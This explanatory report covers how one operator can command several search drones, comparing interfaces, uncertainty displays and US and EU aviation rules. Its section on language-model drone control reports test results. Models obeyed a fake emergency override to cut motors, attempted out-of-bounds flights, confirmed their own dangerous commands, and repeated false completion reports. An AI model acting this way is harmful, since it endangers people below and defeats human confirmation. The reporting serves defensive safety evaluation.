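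| Language | The sentence itself | What "first" and "away" mean, and every command | A reply in words, perhaps with a route | A fluent description of a wrong plan |
| Advice | Yes or no to a suggestion | The suggestion | A ranked list of actions | A sensible suggestion that ignores what only she knows |

### Points on a map

With a basic waypoint planner, the operator resolves every ambiguity herself. If the north bank is 600 metres long and 100 metres deep, and the camera covers a strip 25 metres wide, she needs four strips and eight points. Many planners draw the strips once she outlines the area, but she still has to choose a drone and shorten any strip that comes too near the line. The plan is easy to check because the whole route is on the map before take-off. But it is also rigid, so if the drone fails halfway, no drone covers the remaining strips until she makes a new plan.

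Schleich and colleagues built a more capable planner for the consumer drones they fly without GPS. The operator can type coordinates, mark positions on a satellite image, or place a marker in a 3D model that software builds from all the drones' cameras. The software adds standard patterns such as circles, plans a path around the obstacles in the model, and sends each drone one waypoint at a time. The operator sees the mission in the model and on the satellite image, next to live video.

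She can also guide one drone by hand. In what the team calls carrot mode, she uses a gamepad to move a virtual target through the 3D model, and the drone follows it, arriving a little late. She moves a target instead of commanding the drone's speed because the target responds on her screen at once, while she would see the result of a speed command only after a delay.

The order about the north bank depends heavily on how well the 3D model lines up with the map. Without GPS, the system uses the first drone's starting position and direction as its reference. If that direction is 3 degrees off, a power line copied from a satellite image will be 26 metres out of place at a distance of half a kilometre. All the drones share the reference, so they will all place the line in the same wrong position.

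Schleich and colleagues tested delays, flight to a target, obstacle avoidance, a door crossing and mapping. They had yet to run their planned study with first responders, so there is no evidence of how well a rescuer can use the interface. Each drone also has its own remote control. A safety pilot must use it to enable automatic flight and can take over by moving the sticks. If every drone needs its own safety pilot, operating three drones takes four people, including the operator.

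### Plays

*Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) describes Playbook, an interface modelled on the way a coach calls plays in team sports. Because the players have practised a play, the coach can call it by name and change one detail without explaining the rest. Playbook stores each tactic as a hierarchy of smaller tasks with adjustable settings. The operator calls a tactic and specifies as much or as little detail as she likes. Planning software fills in the rest and checks whether the result is feasible.

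A "search bank" play might have settings for the bank, the number of drones, the height, the distance from hazards and what to do about a warm shape. The valley operator sets the bank to north and the distance to 60 metres, and leaves the other settings alone. On a quiet day she might also choose the drones and the direction of the strips. Miller and Parasuraman describe a trade-off in which leaving more to the software saves her work but makes it harder for her to predict what the drones will do. With a play, she can decide how much to leave to the software each time she gives an order.

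Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple version in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Robots*. Participants played capture the flag with up to eight simulated robots against an equal number of opponents. In the first experiment, plays raised the success rate and shortened missions when people couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, though their workload was slightly higher. The third compared eight interfaces that offered different amounts of flexibility. The flexible ones worked better with four robots, but no better with eight.

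That last result may arise because choosing how to give an order also takes time, and a person with eight robots has none to spare. The experiments are two decades old and used a game in which losing a robot had little consequence, so they support the general idea of plays better than any particular number of robots.

Plays have two weaknesses in a search. An operator in a hurry may leave the distance from hazards at the designer's default, which might be 10 metres, even if it doesn't suit the search. The library may also lack a play she needs. If the ground team hears a whistle and no play makes the drones hover out of earshot, she has to fall back on waypoints.

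### Sand tables

Commanders have long planned on sand tables, which are scale models of the terrain. In the OFFSET exercises, the commander of the robot teams led by Raytheon BBN wore a headset to look down on a virtual one, a model of the mock town. Walker, Hamell and colleagues, including Christopher Miller of Playbook, describe this interface in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (2024). According to *FleetScape*, I3 supports planning for a whole fleet but doesn't let the commander control one vehicle without leaving the mission view. That matters because some of the commanders' heaviest workloads came when they had to deal with problems with individual robots.

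FleetScape is designed to combine both kinds of control in one interface. The operator wears a mixed-reality headset and sees a miniature city floating in the room in front of her. The model shows the drones, their routes, the boundaries around buildings, the points still to inspect and the surfaces already scanned. A flat map and a text board with each drone's status sit beside it. She can let a drone inspect by itself, place waypoints for it in the model, or fly it by hand using its camera. She can fly only one drone by hand at a time, while the others continue by themselves or hold position if they have a problem.

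An early version centred the model on the selected drone, then rotated, zoomed and followed it. Pilots found that they lost track of the wider mission, so the designers replaced this with a gentler zoom. The designers had also hoped to do everything on the sand table, but pilots wanted the map and the text board for a stable overview and quick access to alerts.

Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, then tried the system on a simulated inspection of five buildings. Each did three seven-minute sessions, with five, 10 and 15 drones in varying order. The researchers froze each session three times to ask SAGAT questions: once during normal flight, once during a GPS failure, and once when GPS failed while drones were returning to land. The pilots also rated their workload from 1 to 10.

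| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The researchers conclude that pilots can manage five to 10 drones while keeping their awareness. With more than that, pilots became reactive. With five drones, they rerouted aircraft to finish the smaller buildings first. With 15, one pilot said his priority was to keep every drone safe, and another ran through a mental checklist of coverage, alarms and batteries. One licensed pilot called five comfortable and 10 "pushing it", and said he would fly 15 only in a simulator.

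The scores fit the lower end of that range better than the upper end. Nearly all the drop in pilots' awareness of the drones' condition came between five and 10 drones. The researchers' timings also support the lower end. They estimated that each drone needed about 40 seconds of attention in a seven-minute session, for take-offs, GPS failures and rerouting. Ten drones would keep a pilot busy for 94 per cent of the session, and 15 would need nearly 10 minutes of work in those seven minutes. As a rule of thumb, performance suffers when pilots are busy more than 70 per cent of the time, which would put the limit at seven drones.

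The experiment's set-up may partly explain two other results. As the fleet grew, pilots got better at naming the buildings where drones were working. The researchers credit the display of scanned surfaces, but with 15 drones and five buildings, naming all five becomes a good guess. The fall in points covered per drone was also partly unavoidable, because there were only 532 points. If each counted once, 15 drones could average at most 35.5.

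The study had no other interface for comparison, so it can't show that a sand table works better than a flat map. Six pilots are also too few for precise averages, and the simulation left out radio delays and dropouts. The study still gives good reasons to want some features. Pilots struggled to pick out moving drones in crowded parts of the model and went back to the text board to select them. Two pilots suggested grouping the drones by building and commanding each group as a unit, which is close to what OFFSET's tactics did.

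For the valley, a 3D model is useful mainly because it shows height. On a flat map, a drone 20 metres from the power line looks the same whether it is above, below or level with the cable. But the model can show the line only if someone has added it, and an operator looking at a convincing scene may be less likely to wonder what is missing.

### Priorities, and software that gives advice

The operator can rate how valuable each part of the valley is instead of drawing routes. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a search simulator that works this way. The map is divided into 25 to 50 areas, and the operator gives each a probability of containing a missing person. She also marks areas as easy or difficult to search, which determines how high and fast the drones fly and how readily they raise an alarm. Software assigns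 the areas to the drones, which sweep them in parallel strips.

A priority is weaker than an order because it doesn't guarantee which area the drone will search first. One part of the planner picks the next area by dividing the chance of finding someone by the time needed to fly there and search. If the operator gives the north bank a 30 per cent chance and the south bank 20 per cent, but the north bank takes 12 minutes and the south bank takes five, the planner picks the south bank.

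north bank: 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5 per cent per minute

south bank: 20 ÷ 5 = 4 per cent per minute

By this rule the drones start on the south bank, although she rated the north bank higher. To change the order, she would have to raise the north bank above 48 per cent, a figure she doesn't believe. The software's choice may be better, but if she has a reason to want the north bank first, such as failing light there, she needs a separate way to set the order. She also needs a way to close the area around the power line, because a low priority would still allow a drone to fly across it.

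Barr and colleagues added an advising agent, a program that suggests what the operator should do next. They recorded people running the simulated search, then made about 1,000 artificial runs by varying those people's choices. They used these runs to train a machine-learning model to estimate how each action would affect the rest of the mission. During a search, the agent estimates the value of possible actions, such as checking a detection, freeing a stuck drone or changing the alarm threshold. It lists the three with the highest estimated value, but the operator can ignore them.

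In the experiment, each participant supervised six simulated drones in four 20-minute searches, two with the agent and two without. Half the participants used the agent first. With the agent, they found 20 per cent more targets and scanned 26.2 per cent more of the area. They rated their workload at 57.5 out of 100 with the agent and 58.9 without, which is not a significant difference. Much of the benefit may have come from actions that people tend to neglect. On average, participants adjusted search settings 6.75 times with the agent and 2.25 times without it. Of the 6.75 adjustments, 4.25 were on the agent's advice.

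The gain in area is better supported than the gain in targets. Barr and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement. For targets the result was p = 0.04, so chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about one time in 25. A two-sided test, which also checks whether the agent made things worse, would double that to 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Most of the participants were technology workers or computer science students who played video games. The experiment did not measure automation bias, because it did not include deliberately bad advice.

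The agent also couldn't read the messages that told operators about new intelligence, such as where the missing people might have gone. It could advise the valley operator to free a stuck drone, but she would have to think of searching the north bank first herself. In a preliminary trial, advice and drone alerts appeared in separate tabs, and people answered the alerts and missed the advice. The team then put both in one list in different colours.

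Copilot, CoSTAR's assistant for the Subterranean Challenge, helped with procedure instead. Launching four ground robots involved about 60 tasks, such as switching on a sensor or starting software, which a crew member used to read out from paper checklists. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* describes how Copilot generated the tasks for whichever robots the supervisor selected and rescheduled them about every 1.5 seconds. Before each task, Copilot checked that the necessary conditions were met. It then ran the task or prompted a person to do it, checked the result, and retried if necessary. It alerted the supervisor only after repeated failure. The supervisor still gave the final go-ahead before a robot entered the course.

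The first version saved the supervisor from having to remember tasks, but he still had to start and confirm most of them, which gave him another program to attend to. So the team automated more of the steps and put each robot's tasks next to its health readings. It also combined the robots' status and the 3D map, which had been in separate programs, on one screen modelled on strategy games. One click took him to a robot, and another took him back to the overview. To send robots to the north bank, he would have clicked on their network of known safe paths and marked a high-priority destination.

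In the first preliminary run at the final event, the team launched six robots in 5 minutes 31 seconds. In an earlier round without Copilot, it had needed more than 5.5 minutes for each robot. The new screen for checking possible finds was designed to cut each review from about 90 seconds to 15. But the robots, the crew and the interface had all changed between rounds, so nobody can tell how much Copilot contributed. The team didn't measure the supervisor's workload.

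For part of the final run, he went back to an older debugging program because it showed which ground each robot had classified as risky, which the new screen did not. When a drone won't enter part of the north bank, its operator needs the same sort of information to tell a real obstacle from a software error.

### From a sentence to a flight

A language model lets the operator type or speak the order as she thinks of it. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, connect two existing standards to do this. The Model Context Protocol is a common way for AI applications to find and use outside tools. MAVLink is the set of messages that ground stations exchange with autopilots such as ArduPilot and PX4. For the valley order, the chain would work like this:

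1. The operator types the sentence into an application on her computer.
2. The application sends it to the language model along with descriptions of 98 tools, such as taking off, uploading a route or reading the battery level.
3. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to upload 16 waypoints along the north bank.
4. The application passes the request to a server, which checks it against limits on height, speed and area, among other rules.
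5. If the request passes, the server translates it into MAVLink and the autopilot carries it out.
6. The result goes back to the model, which requests another tool or reports that the job is finished.

The autopilot keeps the aircraft stable throughout, so a model that takes several seconds to answer can't make it fall. But the model may have to turn "first" and "away" into coordinates at step 3, and if it gets them wrong, the later steps can carry out the wrong plan without error.

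Ramos Silva and Burke ran more than 1,000 simulated trials and judged success from flight data instead of the models' own reports. The main set covered 11 model configurations, each of which attempted most missions five times. On six ordinary tasks (five flights and one change to an autopilot setting), their success rates ranged from 76 to 100 per cent with the ArduPilot autopilot and from 60 to 100 per cent with PX4. Eight of the 11 reached at least 90 per cent with ArduPilot, and seven did with PX4. A fixed script without a language model completed every mission it could run, so the model's contribution is to let a person make requests in ordinary words.

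These requests were much clearer than the valley order. One was to fly a square with 60-metre sides at a height of 20 metres, going north first, then east, south and west. On the ordinary flights, the model never had to find something on a map and keep a vague distance from it. The success rates therefore mostly measure how well models carry out precise instructions, and models could easily do worse with looser ones.

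The team also flew real quadcopters. The GPS-denied flights took place in an indoor cage ten feet (about 3 metres) across, with a lidar and a downward camera for positioning and Wi-Fi for the link. They show that the chain can command a drone without GPS, but the cage was too small for drift to build up or the link to fade. Models from five providers later flew a new mission, ten times out of ten, on two GPS-guided drones in a netted outdoor cage. A safety pilot could override every flight by radio.

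Most of the models ran in remote data centres, so the valley operator would need an internet connection at the trailhead. Even then, neither she nor the model could reach Drone 4 behind the ridge. In one simulated flight of 37.8 minutes, run by a script rather than a language model, the autopilot held the whole flight plan and kept flying when the program controlling the mission disconnected for four minutes. When language models supervised a long survey themselves, only three of nine succeeded. A model might therefore help her write Drone 4's plan before it leaves, but the drone should carry a complete plan that it can follow without the model.

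### Misunderstandings, and how to catch them

Some errors occur because the model misunderstands what the operator meant. If it takes "first" to mean "start there", the drones may leave the north bank half searched and move on. Models can also fail to follow instructions that specify a number. Ramos Silva and Burke asked for a hover of about ten seconds in 110 simulated trials, and only 26 hovers came within two seconds of that. The hovers lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. The models had no clock and no command for waiting, so they could only let time pass by requesting more readings. In nine cases, a model wrote that it would wait ten seconds but included the command that ended the wait in the same message. All 110 trials still counted as successes because the scoring checked height and landing but not duration.

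People also leave out conditions that seem too obvious to mention. In another simulated mission, models had to find the nearest hospital, fly there and come back. One model reached the hospital and drew a new permitted area around it that excluded home, so the server blocked every command to return. Similarly, an operator who says "stay away from the power line" assumes that the drone will also keep a safe way back to its own side of the line.

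A plan can also look right and be wrong. Three of the models failed all five attempts to build and fly a three-point mission on PX4. Some failures came from the team's own server, which reported unfinished missions as complete, and models repeated the false report. Even after the team fixed this, the drone sometimes took off and climbed but never flew away from its starting point. Height causes similar trouble because "20 metres" can mean above the ground, above the take-off point or above sea level. The team found five cases in its own code where mixing these up turned a height of 20 metres into a command to fly underground. In the valley, a height of 20 metres above the trailhead is inside the hillside wherever the ground is more than 20 metres higher than the trailhead.

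Before take-off, the software can summarise the plan for the operator to check. The summary should come from the waypoints the software is about to send, because a model asked to paraphrase its own plan may repeat its misunderstanding. It might read: "Drones 1 and 2, north bank, four strips, then south bank; closest approach to power line 34 metres; 18 minutes." If the operator wants a real gap of 30 metres and the drones' positions may be 30 metres off, the plan has to show at least 60, so she can see at once that 34 is too close. The scored trials ran unattended, so they don't show how many errors a person would catch this way.

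Simulation can reveal problems in the same plan that are hard to see in a summary, such as a battery that runs out on the last strip or two drones that meet at a corner. It would also have revealed the drone that never left its starting point. But if the simulated valley omits the power line, a route that runs straight through the line will pass the test.

Hard limits on the server catch some of what gets past the other checks, and they have the strongest measured results. In 110 trials, Ramos Silva and Burke told models to fly 50 kilometres away, far outside the permitted area. The models declined 48 times and tried to comply in the other 62, and the server blocked all 62 attempts. Checking these limits added about a tenth of a millisecond to each command.

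Asking for confirmation worked less well. For dangerous actions such as stopping the motors, the server returned a warning and a code, and the client had to repeat the command with the code. This blocked accidental commands and commands with forged codes. But the code went to the language model, so a model that kept trying could confirm its own command. When the models received a fake emergency override with an instruction to cut the motors, one configuration did so in all ten trials. The same model refused every time with its reasoning mode switched on. This is only one pair of configurations, but it shows that the confirmation has to go to a person through a channel the model can't use.

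Checking a command's format offers even less protection, because a correctly formatted command can still be dangerous. Ramos Silva and Burke cite tests of the Device Context Protocol, a system for small electronic devices, in which ordinary format checks blocked none of 138 attempts to exceed a model's permissions.

The team wrote its own attacks and ran them on its own server, so outsiders may find weaknesses the team missed. The limits can also fail without GPS, because the server compares the boundary with a position that may be wrong. And the server can't keep the drone away from a power line that nobody has entered. A rescue service could load known lines before every search, so that the operator's sentence would only add limits to those already set.

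### Showing uncertainty, old data and silence

The operator has to judge from her screen whether the drones are following her order, however she gives it. A sharp icon shows neither Drone 2's position error nor the age of Drone 4's last report.

An uncertain position should appear as an area that grows between fixes. Since estimators can be far too confident, its radius should be the larger of two values, the estimator's own uncertainty and

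error of the last fix + drift rate × distance flown since

If Drone 2's last fix was accurate to 5 metres, and it has since flown for four minutes at 10 metres per second with 1 per cent drift, the circle showing where it could be has a radius of 29 metres. An alarm should sound when the edge of that circle touches the closed zone around the power line, even if its centre is well clear. If map matching has found two likely places, the screen should show both, because one large circle around them would mostly cover ground where the drone isn't.

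The interface should have a separate indicator for the age of the data. A drone may have sent a message half a second ago about a position it last confirmed four minutes ago, so the operator needs to see both times. When video freezes, the screen should show the age of the image in large figures, because a frozen image of a forest looks much like live video of one. When a drone marks a warm shape on the map, the mark should keep the drone's position uncertainty from the time of the sighting, even if that uncertainty later changes.

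A drone that is out of contact is harder to show on the map. After three minutes at 10 metres per second, Drone 4 could be anywhere within 1.8 kilometres of its last report, and a circle that size would cover most of the map. The drone's plan narrows this down. The screen could show the last confirmed position with its time, a hollow icon where the plan says the drone should be, and the time it is due back at the ridge. The hollow icon has to look clearly different from the confirmed position, or the operator may mistake a forecast for a report. She should get an alarm only when the drone is overdue.

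Pilots have tried one of these features, the display of position uncertainty, in FleetScape. It drew an area of up to 3 metres around each miniature drone. When the uncertainty was more than 1 metre, FleetScape marked the signal as lost, and a drone inspecting by itself stopped and waited for help. During these failures, pilots used the model for a rough position and the camera for precise flying. But no pilot flew without the uncertainty areas, so the study can't show whether the areas helped. The simulator also kept the true error about as large as the displayed area, so pilots never flew with an estimator that understated its error.

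None of the studies of FleetScape, CoSTAR's interface or the advising agent tested displays of old data or lost contact. CoSTAR's robots regularly explored beyond radio range, and its screen showed signal strength across the course. The team measured launch times and where the supervisor spent his time, but not whether he knew what a robot was doing while it was out of contact.

More drones also make it harder to show all this at once. FleetScape reduced clutter by showing full detail only for the selected drone and simple markers for the rest. The valley operator has room for every circle and clock with four drones, but with 15 the designer has to hide something, and the operator may not have selected the drone whose uncertainty she most needs to see.

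## What do civil aviation rules let one person supervise?

In the United States, the valley operator couldn't legally command four drones by herself without special permission, however good her screen was. Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which dates from 2016, covers most working flights by drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). It bars anyone from acting as remote pilot in command of more than one drone at a time. Without that permission, four drones need four certificated pilots, even if the aircraft fly themselves.

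To qualify, a pilot has to pass a written test on subjects such as airspace and weather, but not a flying test. During the flight she has final authority. She must be able to direct the drone so that it stays within the rules, and must make sure it won't endanger anyone if she loses control of it. Part 107 doesn't require control sticks for this, so a command that changes the drone's course or sends it home may be enough. The drone also has to stay within sight, so flying Drones 3 and 4 beyond the ridge would break the rules.

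The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive both limits for an applicant who shows that the flight will still be safe. Drone light shows have used such waivers for years, with one pilot in charge of hundreds of aircraft. Those drones follow a rehearsed script over a closed area, so the pilot has little to decide except when to start and whether to stop. A person supervising a search has far more to judge, even with four drones.

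### One pilot and four police drones

In September 2025 the FAA allowed the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department to have one pilot supervise up to four Skydio X10 drones at once. The New York Power Authority, a public electricity company, received a similar approval in January 2026. The FAA then created a quicker procedure for public safety organisations, and 12 more agencies received approvals, including the police in New York City, San Francisco and Oklahoma City. These details come from *The BVLOS revolution continues* (BVLOS means beyond visual line of sight), a sponsored article by Skydio, which makes the drones and helps agencies apply. It is reasonable evidence of who received approval, but weak evidence of how well one pilot copes with four drones.

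According to Skydio, the approvals build on earlier ones for single drones. Those earlier approvals keep the drones low, typically up to 200 feet (about 60 metres) above the ground or within 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft rarely fly. The pilot's system also receives ADS-B, the radio signal many crewed aircraft use to broadcast their position. Skydio doesn't reproduce any conditions the FAA set for the pilots, such as their training, the length of their shifts or what they must do when two drones need help at the same time.

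A pilot responsible for up to four drones can often focus on one. In one of Skydio's examples, she sends a second drone to relieve one that is low on battery. In another, she sends a drone to a new emergency while the first flies home and lands. In both cases, software handles the routine flight while she concentrates on a scene elsewhere. Of Skydio's examples, only the inspections and security patrols involve four missions at once, and those follow preprogrammed routes.

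If a problem affects the whole fleet, the operator can pause all the drones, make them descend or send them home with one click. This saves time when a helicopter approaches, but only drones with a working link will receive the command. By default, Skydio's drones return by themselves when they lose their connection, which suits a city better than the valley.

### Part 108, the rule that isn't final

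The FAA wants to replace most of these waivers with Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond visual line of sight. It published its proposal on 7 August 2025 and received more than 3,000 comments, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). A presidential order called for a final rule by 1 February 2026, but a government shutdown and a second round of comments delayed the rule.

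At the start of December 2026 the FAA still hadn't issued the final rule, so nobody could rely on it to fly. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the White House office that reviews regulations had been examining it since 10 July, and that Congress had set a deadline of 7 December. The final text may not differ much from the proposal. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reported that Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, told an industry event in 2026 that the public version was "very much what's coming".

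Part 108 would move much of the responsibility from a pilot to an organisation. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two kinds of approval. Lower-risk operations with limited fleets would need a permit, while larger or riskier ones would need a certificate, a training programme and a formal system for managing safety. A certificated company would have to fill two positions:

- an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety and security, including whether staff are properly trained and flights meet the rules;
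- a flight coordinator, who directly oversees the aircraft and intervenes if necessary to keep conditions safe.

Neither the supervisor nor the flight coordinator would need an FAA pilot certificate. The flight coordinator is closest to the mission commander in the earlier sections, but the supervisor would be responsible for many of the arrangements the coordinator depends on to do the job.

The proposal sets no single limit on drones per person. According to the fact sheet, the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case. Zoldi's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* describes an industry meeting where experts complained that this would produce inconsistent results. They read the draft as letting one person supervise a fleet on some routine missions but only one drone on others, especially under permits, even when the drones fly themselves. Many at the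 meeting had a commercial interest in allowing more drones per supervisor, but their objection is good if the drones, the area and the supervisor's work are the same in both cases.

Operators would need adequate radio coverage across their area and a procedure for losing contact with a drone. They would also have to report losses of control or communication to the FAA. Manufacturers would have to protect their aircraft from intentional electronic interference, which presumably includes jamming. The fact sheet lists no specific response for a drone that can no longer determine its position.

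These requirements suit a delivery route better than the valley. The valley operator would have trouble showing adequate coverage of the gully, because the drones lose contact on every flight over the ridge. The FAA would also have to approve the area beforehand, and the drones would have to take off from designated places with controlled access, which may rule out a public trailhead. Current waivers might therefore suit a rescue team better than Part 108, the rule meant to replace them, at least until the FAA explains how the rule would apply to emergencies in unexpected places.

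### Europe starts with the risk

The European Union sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. A search with several drones out of sight would normally fall into the middle one, called "specific", in which the operator usually needs an authorisation from a national aviation authority. Most applicants use a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), which works roughly like this:

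1. The applicant describes the aircraft, the area, the crew and the procedures for when something fails.
2. She works out the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Measures such as closing off the area can reduce it.
3. She estimates the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft, which depends mainly on the airspace.
4. The two risks together give a level from I to VI. At higher levels, she needs stronger safety measures and better evidence that they work. These cover the crew's training, the radio link, the operator's display, and outside services such as satellite positioning.

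She also has to show that the drone is unlikely to leave its area and endanger people nearby. SORA sets no universal ratio of drones to pilots, so the applicant has to justify the ratio she proposes. In the United States, Part 107 starts from a limit of one drone per pilot, and the applicant argues for an exception. The results may be similar because both authorities judge a particular crew, aircraft and place, but a European applicant starts with a common list of risks to work through.

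European law also raises a problem for flights beyond radio range. It defines a remote pilot as someone who flies manually, or who monitors an automatic flight and can change its course at any time. If the pilot cannot intervene, the flight is autonomous. Official guidance makes an exception for an accidental loss of the link, but that exception is harder to apply to Drone 4's planned twelve minutes in the gully. A rescue service would need to discuss that part of the plan with the authority instead of presenting it as an ordinary contingency.

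### How far a delivery pilot's job can stretch

Some of the best evidence on higher ratios comes from Wing, the delivery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Julie Adams, who led the study of swarm commanders at Fort Campbell, evaluated Wing's pilots for an FAA research programme. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) includes her presentation of the 2024 results to the group, which studies how *m* people can manage *N* aircraft.

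The pilots watched for other aircraft and dealt with conflicts while the researchers varied the number of drones and "nests", the sites from which Wing's drones fly. Workload and situation awareness did not differ much between 10 and 24 nests, although the pilots interacted with the system more often as the number of nests rose. More active drones didn't increase the workload either. Adams reported that the need to communicate affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did.

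Delivery drones fly planned routes and need little help, unlike the drones in the simulated building inspections, where pilots struggled with more than five to 10 at once. The Wing results therefore support a high number of drones per pilot for flights like Wing's, but give little reason to expect the same number in the valley.

However, when two air-traffic conflicts arose, the pilots had the lowest overall workload but worse situation awareness. A regulator who approved a ratio because pilots reported or showed a manageable workload could miss this. Aptima's account also omits the number of pilots, so the finding of "no major differences" is hard to interpret.

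The 10 to 24 nests were conditions in an experiment, not an approved ratio of aircraft to staff. A nest may have several drones or none in the air, and the count leaves out the people who load parcels and maintain aircraft. A task analysis is a better basis for setting a ratio. A report by the company Anzen, published by the FAA, uses one and sets out simulation and flight tests to check the resulting ratio. The tests should include cases where several drones need help at once.

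### A thin safety record

None of these accounts gives an accident rate for flights in which one pilot supervised several drones. Skydio describes its system as safe but gives no figures for flight hours, incidents or near misses in the one-to-four operations. The experts in Zoldi's account mention hundreds of thousands of flights over densely populated areas under existing approvals, but they don't separate flights with one drone per pilot from the rest. Wing's evaluation measured workload and awareness but not accidents.

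In December 2024, drones under one pilot at a holiday light show in Orlando, Florida, collided and fell, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. The accident shows that a mistake in a multi-drone operation can affect several aircraft within seconds, leaving the pilot little to do except stop the rest. It can't be used to estimate how often a four-drone police patrol would crash, because a light show is very different from police work.

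Even an accident-free year may say less than it seems to. If no accident happens in a given number of flight hours, a useful approximation for the highest rate still consistent with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ hours flown without an accident

To show that the rate is below one accident per 100,000 hours, operators would need to fly 300,000 hours without an accident. If each of the 14 organisations in Skydio's account logged 10 hours of multi-drone flight a day (an invented figure), this would take them nearly six years. Until then, the regulator has to rely partly on simulations, each drone's failure rate and minor incidents.

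Part 108 could improve the data. Operators would report each drone's total hours, unplanned landings, and losses of control or communication. The fact sheet doesn't list the number of drones per coordinator among the reported figures, but companies would have to record the date, time and duration of every flight and the staff assigned to it. The FAA could use those records to work out how many drones someone was supervising when an incident happened. If it also counted flights without incidents, it could compare incident rates for people supervising one, two and four drones.

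### What a pilot learns when the safety pilot leaves

NASA's Langley Research Center has changed the operator's job in stages. In earlier flights, the operator sent the drone along its route from a ground station, but a safety pilot in the field watched the drone, remained in command and could override the ground station at any moment. When NASA began planning flights beyond anyone's sight in 2023, it had to move command to the ground station (Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues, *Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program*).

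| Qualification | Position | Permitted flights | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-station operator | Second in command | Within sight | General training and training on the project's own system |
| Remote ground-station operator | Second in command | Also from a distant control room, with a safety pilot in the field | Field experience, an hour of simulation, recent practice within 90 days |
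| Remote operator as pilot in command | In command | Also beyond sight, with no safety pilot | Both earlier qualifications, the new course, recent practice within 90 days |

The new course lasted three days. Trainees spent two days in a simulator connected to real drone hardware, then took a test on the third, working through prepared scenarios. The course isn't evidence that a beginner could learn the job in three days, because trainees already worked on the project and held both lower qualifications. They also needed an FAA medical examination and training in working as a crew. Only five people met the entry requirements.

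Researchers interviewed operators, watched them work and broke the job into goals and smaller tasks to find out what to teach. Under the resulting requirements, the pilot does much of her work before take-off. She has to check the route and possible emergency landing sites, and correctly set the drone's boundary and its responses to a lost link. During flight she monitors its GPS signal, battery, health and surroundings, and she may have to end the flight to avoid other traffic.

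NASA's emergency landing rule, which required the drone to be able to land within two minutes, shows how much planning this involves. Planners set aside 30 seconds as a buffer, 22 for the rapid part of the descent and 25 for the slow part, which left 43 seconds to reach the site. At 30 knots, or about 15 metres per second, the drone could cover roughly 660 metres in that time, so it always needed a suitable site within about that distance, with an allowance for wind.

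After the safety pilot was removed, the operator still had help from a radar operator, a second person watching the airspace and a range safety officer in the control room. Flights also needed at least three miles of visibility and steady winds of no more than 12 knots. A rescue service that adopted the new job title without the radar, the colleagues or the weather limits would be asking much more of its operator.

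An operator supervising several drones also needs triage, the skill of deciding which drone needs help first and whether someone else should take it over. NASA's Mike Politowicz described one method to the working group, in which an operator hands an "unhealthy" aircraft to a colleague, who can give it full attention while the first operator looks after the others. The method takes into account how quickly someone can do the necessary tasks and whether those tasks need sustained attention.

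Handing over one troubled drone is quicker than handing over three healthy ones. But the colleague has to work out what has happened while the drone is still in trouble, whereas the first operator already knows. The handover is probably worthwhile if the drone will need help for ten minutes, but the first operator should send the command if the drone needs only one in the next 20 seconds. The method also requires a colleague with time to spare, and the valley team of two may not have one.

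It is disputed whether supervisors still need to fly by hand. DLA Piper reports that many operators objected to Part 108's simplified controls, which would let a coordinator give high-level commands but not steer. They argued that this would remove human intervention as a last line of defence and stop operations that rely on skilled pilots. A counter-proposal on the news site DroneXL (2025) would keep the new rule for highly automated flights but add a separate pathway for low-risk ones, with a certificated pilot who flies manually or uses simple programmed routes. NASA's course included manual control, and Skydio's pilots can take over one drone with a click.

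The Wallsend crash is a good argument for keeping the control sticks, because they still worked when the return button didn't, although flying by hand is dangerous with delayed video and little practice. An operator can do without stick skills only if the drone has a tested safe response for the failures that now require them. A pilot who practises once a year is a poor substitute for that response.

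### Who answers for a drone that nobody can steer?

The FAA argues that the pilot's certificate can be dropped because technology has already taken over much of the pilot's work. In the proposal's introduction, quoted in another DroneXL article (2025), the agency wrote that the pilot's role "has and will continue to decrease". Commercial UAV News describes the result as a shift from certifying individuals to holding the company accountable for the people it assigns. The industry experts in Zoldi's account welcomed the shift because it relieves pilots of liability for risks that the organisation controls.

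A fair test is whether the coordinator knew, or should have known, about the danger and had a command that could have prevented the harm in time. The table applies this test to some possible accidents to show where the duty would most reasonably lie, though a court may decide differently.

| What happened | What the coordinator could do | Who should mainly answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| She ignored a clear warning and launched in forbidden wind | Cancel the launch | The coordinator |
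| She missed an alarm because three other drones also needed her | Deal with one at a time | The company that set the ratio |
| After losing its link, the drone followed its procedure and landed on a busy path | Nothing by then | The company that approved the procedure |
| The drone reported a precise position that was 40 metres wrong | Nothing, unless another display showed the error | The maker, if it should have found the fault in testing |

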